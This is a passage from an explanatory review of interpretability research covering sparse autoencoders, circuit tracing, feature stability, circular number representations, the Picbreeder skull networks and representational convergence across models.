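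People also memorise what 6 and 9 make, but the rest of the model's method differs from the one taught in schools, where pupils carry the 1 and add the tens exactly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95, and it described the school method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

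The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also appears in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and its last digit comes from adding 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is easy to understand once explained, but it is unlikely to appear on a list of human concepts.

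Labelling features was difficult even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature a detector of sums ending in 5, based on examples in ordinary text, but it was a lookup feature for 6 and 9. They caught such mistakes because they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can test a feature for refusing requests, for example, on every possible request, so labels for features like that are less certain.

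Other graphs look more like human reasoning. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas, which then helped produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But they chose these examples from their successes, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

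### Random networks with understandable features

Nobody can check 30 million features by hand, so researchers usually score them automatically. One language model writes a description of a feature from examples of text that activate it. Another uses the description to predict which new pieces of text activate the feature. If its predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what this score measures. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the average and spread of each table of weights. The randomized models could no longer predict text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized and original models and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

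In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even if the network has learned nothing. When the researchers ran a control that gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test doesn't accept just anything.

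Heap and his co-authors found that the features did differ in how many different tokens activated each one. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they were more abstract, while in the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and his colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that features reflect something the model learned, not that features from trained models are meaningless. The scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small.

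In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the autoencoder random instead of the language model. They first used artificial activations of 100 numbers each, built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, meaning that their squared error was 29% of the error from always guessing the average. But three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% and one of the others found 3 out of 3,200.

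Korznikov's team also compared autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3, for which nobody knows the true features. They tested ordinary autoencoders against versions in which some parts were random and couldn't learn freely. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. On recognising a concept such as positive sentiment from a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The third test was to edit one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The partly random versions scored 0.73 on this test, and the ordinary ones scored 0.72.

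The most successful of these versions started from random directions, but training could turn each of them by up to 37°, which leaves a lot of room for learning. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the ordinary autoencoder. With completely fixed directions, this fell to 58%, and the editing scores fell too. Fixed directions still matched the ordinary autoencoder at recognising concepts in one setting. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

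### Different dictionaries from the same model

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of one autoencoder to those of the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible, and counted a match as a shared feature if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

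The two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. The two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Autoencoders with the original penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the original penalty and smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement.

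Many of the unmatched features were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. So any single dictionary probably misses many understandable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The stable features more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. The unstable ones often responded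 to fragments of words, and "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them did little damage to the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones are active less often. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper and still describe every point on it. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the difference between dictionaries comes from describing the same region in different ways, though this also means there is no particular reason to treat any single feature there as the real one.

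### When the most important features disagree

Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), found what seems to be the opposite. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models they tested, including GPT-2, an average of between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. For 50 features chosen at random, the number was between 19 and 27.

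They traced this to a few enormous activations, which models produce at certain tokens and which affect where attention goes. Because of these large values, the activations vary mostly along one direction. An autoencoder has to rebuild that direction and can do so in many ways. Suppose the large activation is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it, with activations of 8.33 each, because their vertical parts cancel. If a researcher removes one of the two, the result is (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), which is far from (10, 0). The removed feature therefore looks very important, although another run may have used a different pair.

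The original penalty discourages this, since it is 16.7λ for the pair and 10λ for the single feature. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does little to discourage the pair. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation size to TopK in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%.

They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the overlap in the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The misleading features made up only about 1% of each dictionary, so the result is compatible with the finding that most unstable features matter little. Even with this correction, two runs shared only 44–68% of the features in their whole dictionaries.

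### Too narrow, or full of holes

Even a stable feature may be narrower than the human concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries divided the word more finely, an effect researchers call feature splitting.

A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. A dictionary with one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion" could use both to rebuild the activations for "lion". If their directions are perpendicular and both have an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ. But if the "lion" feature already includes the direction for L, it needs an activation of only 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The L feature then doesn't activate on "lion", even though the word starts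 with L. Ameisen and colleagues describe the kind of feature this can produce, such as one for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. No person would choose that as a concept, and someone looking only at the strongest examples would probably label it "American cities".

The size of the dictionary therefore affects which concepts it seems to contain. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that no size gives the correct units. Larger dictionaries contained some features that smaller ones had missed, and more specific versions of features that the smaller ones had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features, which split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

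People also use broad and narrow concepts together, so this isn't necessarily a fault. One response is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its features form nested groups of increasing size, and each group has to rebuild the activations as well as it can alone, which encourages broad features to form alongside narrow ones. The other common response is to group features by hand, as Ameisen's team did with the three features for the word "digital" in one of their graphs. That makes a graph much easier to read, but the human concept then comes partly from the person doing the grouping.

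### Days on a circle and numbers on a helix

A dictionary that gives each feature a single direction may also fail to capture some concepts. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. A position on the circle needs two coordinates, so no single direction represents the day. When the researchers changed the position on the circle, the models' answers changed to match on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

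Numbers seem to have a similar structure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models each represent numbers along a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with several circles. On a circle that repeats every ten, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the "Clock" algorithm.

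This result partly agrees with the account of lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the two may look quite different. Both combine a rough size with a more exact calculation that repeats. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as versions of the same method, though a few, such as features for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit on the circles. They also acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to describe the calculation.

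Circles also help explain why dictionaries disagree. An autoencoder can cover a circle with several features that each respond to part of it. If the circle is even, rotating all those parts by the same angle works just as well. Gerasimov's team cites Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that we should therefore expect different runs to divide such concepts differently. People might not recognise one run's feature for "late Tuesday to early Friday", even though they would easily recognise the week as a whole.

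### Are the features useful?

Another way to judge features is to test how useful they are in a practical task. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using them to detect harmful intent in people's messages to a model. Classifiers based on a few autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe on the ordinary activations, especially on kinds of message that hadn't appeared in training. The team decided to lower the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. Another study that year, by Kantamneni and others, compared probes on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage from autoencoder features.

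These tests used concepts the researchers had already chosen and labelled. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied later in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. The feature that helped to date the journal *Polymer* supports this, since few people would have trained a probe for it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the tests on random networks more important, because a surprising feature with a convincing description could still reflect something other than what the model learned.

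### What the features leave out

Explained variance is the usual measure of how complete a dictionary is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applied a typical standard in its main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. But the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied can make this figure misleading. Their autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of the variance lay along that direction, and they left 33% of the rest unexplained. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, standard autoencoders missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training reduced the error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

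The transcoders used in circuit tracing also reproduce a model's computation imperfectly. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 21.7%, and one for a smaller, 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%. When the researchers replaced the smaller model's neurons with the transcoder, the most probable next token matched the original model's only half the time, on a set of tokens that excluded the easiest ones.

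For a single text, researchers can add an "error node" that corrects the transcoder's output wherever it is wrong. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. In one case, the model refused a disguised request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

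Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they also don't explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it had picked out 1945. The graphs show only active features, so they miss cases where a feature matters because something has kept it inactive.

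Graphs of single texts are also hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Because millions of features share the same residual stream, two features can have a strong connection that never affects an answer because they are never active together. One feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections to features with no clear relation to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general.

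## Does the way a network is found change how orderly its features are?

Neurons with several meanings and connections with no clear purpose could be unavoidable in any network that does a hard task, or they could be a side effect of gradient descent. One way to find out is to compare two networks that do the same job but were found by different kinds of search. Kumar, Clune and colleagues did this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images as they might breed dogs.

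### Two networks that draw the same skull

Every Picbreeder image comes from its own small network. The network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the image. Any hidden neuron's activations form an image in the same way, which makes it easy to see what the neuron does.

A user saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program made random changes to the parents' weights, sometimes added a neuron or a connection, and showed the next 15. Nobody set a target, and users could continue from images other people had published.

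One line of descent produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as an ordinary layered one that computes exactly the same function. They gave the same layers new random weights and trained them for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at all 65,536 pixels. The two skulls look identical, but the hidden neurons are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the 12 hidden layers contain a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

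The researchers also changed one weight at a time. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight just distorts the picture. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. They judged the results by eye and chose which examples to print, but published the results for every weight.

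### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms. For example, suppose a network has to draw two eyes, at −0.5 and 0.5 on a line from −1 to 1. One neuron could compute the distance from the centre, and the next could draw a dark spot wherever that distance is between 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the range to 0.5–0.7 moves both eyes outwards. A fractured network has a separate neuron for each eye. It draws the same picture, but changing one neuron's range moves only one eye.

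A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. Suppose one neuron's pattern is the eyes plus twice the mouth, another's is twice the eyes plus the mouth, and the output is a third of their sum. This gives the correct picture, but changing either output weight alters both the eyes and the mouth.

This second example is only a mixture that we can undo, like the earlier one of dog and lamp detectors. The trained skull network might likewise be orderly in directions that don't line up with single neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this by examining the directions in which each layer's activations varied most. The patterns were slightly tidier but still far from those in the evolved network. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which should make the choice of axes irrelevant. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while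 the trained one still broke up. Trained networks that used only ReLU were disorderly too.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has one general method or enough separate ones to cover both cases. They also cite the rough estimates that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. That example is weaker evidence of fracture, because Claude uses the same lookup feature for 6 and 9 when it predicts the year of a journal volume, and an unfractured network should reuse a mechanism across very different contexts.

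### How much can a skull show?

The skull is a single target and the network was trained on every possible input, so it never had to generalise. The loss also did not favour a symmetrical method over an asymmetrical one. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might benefit from learning symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could encourage such learning, but they expect fracture to persist at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are always scarce.

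The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. People selected the skull from what such networks could draw, so we know in advance that a compact, orderly solution exists. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They also tested whether the evolved network's unusually sparse wiring explains its order. They kept the weights of 0 and 1 that encode the wiring, randomised the others again, and trained the network by gradient descent. Many of its features became symmetrical, though the result was fragile and less orderly than the original.

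They then looked for a suitable wiring without copying an evolved network. Their program finds pairs of neurons in the same layer whose activations are very similar, deletes one of each pair, retrains the network and repeats. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining features were clearer and more symmetrical. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights didn't have this effect. The network's depth also mattered, and the best depth varied from picture to picture.

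To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object, such as a skull. The standard methods scored 0 on all three Picbreeder images. The new method always scored above 0, but its lowest scores were only 5–7%. The score is a rough guide, because a weight that does nothing would also pass. The new method also produced some orderly features for new pictures, but the order disappeared when the researchers trained one network to draw three different pictures. More data may therefore not always help, although training on three different pictures is a poor test of what training on thousands of skulls would do.

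Another way to get more order is to reward it directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, first trained an ordinary network to draw the butterfly and again found irregular features. They then added a second network that tries to compress each neuron's pattern over the whole image into two numbers and rebuild it. The main network's loss became

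picture error + λ × rebuilding error,

so training now favoured patterns simple enough to compress. The researchers rescaled each neuron's activations first, because otherwise the main network could have lowered the rebuilding error just by making them smaller.

In the successful runs, the features were much more regular and the butterfly was nearly as accurate, though its body was slightly worse. Other random starting weights gave less orderly results. One of the successful networks contained many near-copies of the same pattern, so it had become more regular without clearly becoming less fractured. Still, gradient descent can evidently reach more orderly networks than it does by default.

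In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that large networks aren't very disorderly in the first place, and that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several meanings. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Zimmermann's group, in which people understood neurons in newer networks no better than those in InceptionV1. It also doesn't show whether the features are fractured, since a neuron can be clear and still be one of several that do the same job.

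### Do separately trained networks converge?

Image networks trained separately learn similar features in their early layers, which we would not expect if gradient descent put features together haphazardly. Besides edge and colour filters, Olah's group found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several architectures, including InceptionV1. The agreement is less complete for other neurons. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues trained copies of one image network from different random weights and matched up their neurons. Some neurons had a close counterpart in another copy and some had none, but groups of neurons often covered the same directions together, as Gerasimov's team later found for sparse autoencoders.

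In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Huh's team mainly measured similarity by comparing neighbours. Suppose we have 1,000 pictures with captions. For one picture, we find the 10 others with the most similar activations in a vision model, then do the same for its caption in a language model. If three of the 10 captions belong to the 10 pictures, the score is 0.3, whereas chance would give about 0.01. The team found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues, however, that the link between performance and similarity appears only with this kind of measure.

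Similarity scores can also rise just because models get bigger. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances of a high score by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for such effects by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then measuring how high the scores still went.

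After this correction, the convergence in layers' overall arrangement largely disappeared. Different models still tended to have the same things as neighbours, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this overlap continued to increase with model size. But the distances between neighbours differed across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are close to which.

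Even a genuine correlation doesn't show that two models represent the same thing. If every horse in a collection of photographs stands on grass, one model could group the photographs by horse and another by grass, and both would place the same photographs near each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

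These findings are consistent with the results from Picbreeder. Neighbour scores measure which inputs a network treats as similar, and either one mechanism or many redundant ones can produce the same similarities. The two skull networks output the same colour for every pixel, so comparing only their outputs would suggest complete convergence.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can compare the mechanisms themselves in networks trained on modular addition. The task works like adding hours on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12, using 30% of all pairs as examples. The network first memorised the examples and failed on other pairs. Much later, it began to get those right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

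Nanda's team worked out the method by examining the network's weights. The network places the numbers around several circles and adds their angles. This resembles the "Clock" method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in language models. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 + 7 becomes 240° + 210° = 450°, which is the same position as 90°, or 3. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

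Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another method, which they called the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that this method starts by adding the two positions as vectors. The sum points halfway between the two numbers, so doubling its angle gives the answer.

| Numbers | Angles | Sum of vectors | Direction | Doubled | Answer |
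|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 240°, 210° | (−1.37, −1.37) | 225° | 450° = 90° | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 30°, 60° | (1.37, 1.37) | 45° | 90° | 3 |
| 0 and 3 | 0°, 90° | (1, 1) | 45° | 90° | 3 |
| 0 and 6 | 0°, 180° | (0, 0) | None | None | None |

Pairs with the same answer lie along one line through the centre, like opposite slices of a pizza. The network can treat the two ends of the line alike by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), as in the detector for an edge with either side bright. The method fails for 0 and 6 because their vectors cancel. But 0 and 6 are in the same place on a second circle with steps of 60°, so a network with several circles can handle pairs that cancel on one of them. The sum also gets shorter as the numbers get further apart. A Clock network's confidence doesn't depend on that distance, which helps researchers tell the methods apart.

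The networks trained on the same examples, so other settings determined which method they used. When Zhong's team forced attention to weigh all its inputs equally, so that it could only add them, networks used the Pizza. With ordinary attention, which can multiply, they tended to use the Clock. The network's width also affected the method, and some networks used several methods at once.

Whether these count as different solutions depends on how closely we look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one method, which finds a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, for example, only 3 leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. A prime such as 59 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so the networks use an approximate version of this method. In a Pizza network, the responses of one group of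 neurons repeat about every 3.93 numbers (59/15), so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the number 4 above it and the number 4 below it. The Clock network in the comparison had the same kind of pattern.

The conditions of training also affect how soon an orderly method appears. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on division with 97 numbers, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks the weights, a typical run needed 98,000 steps to generalise. Adding the penalty for hard-to-compress patterns, here applied to attention, cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the penalty cut it from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs did not generalise in the time allowed. These results are better evidence for the penalty than tidier butterflies are, because they measure success on new problems.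 However, the researchers tuned the penalty by trial and error, and it adds computation to each step.

### Search without a target

Picbreeder searched by trial and error, making random changes to the weights and letting people choose among the results. So a network found by trial and error can still be orderly inside. Unlike gradient descent or the evolution strategies used on language models, this search had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley that used the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients.

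Kumar and colleagues think the reason is the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent optimized for the skull from the start and improved both halves at once, without first finding what they had in common. This explanation fits the three images, but it hasn't been tested directly. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, but it aimed to reproduce the conditions for discovery rather than the quality of the networks.

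A search that rewards only correct outputs can settle on many different internal arrangements. Gradient descent produced a patchwork in the skull network and a method based on trigonometry in the modular addition network, which had to generalise from a fraction of the cases. Language models also have to generalise, but over far more varied data, and nobody has an orderly network with the same abilities to compare them with.
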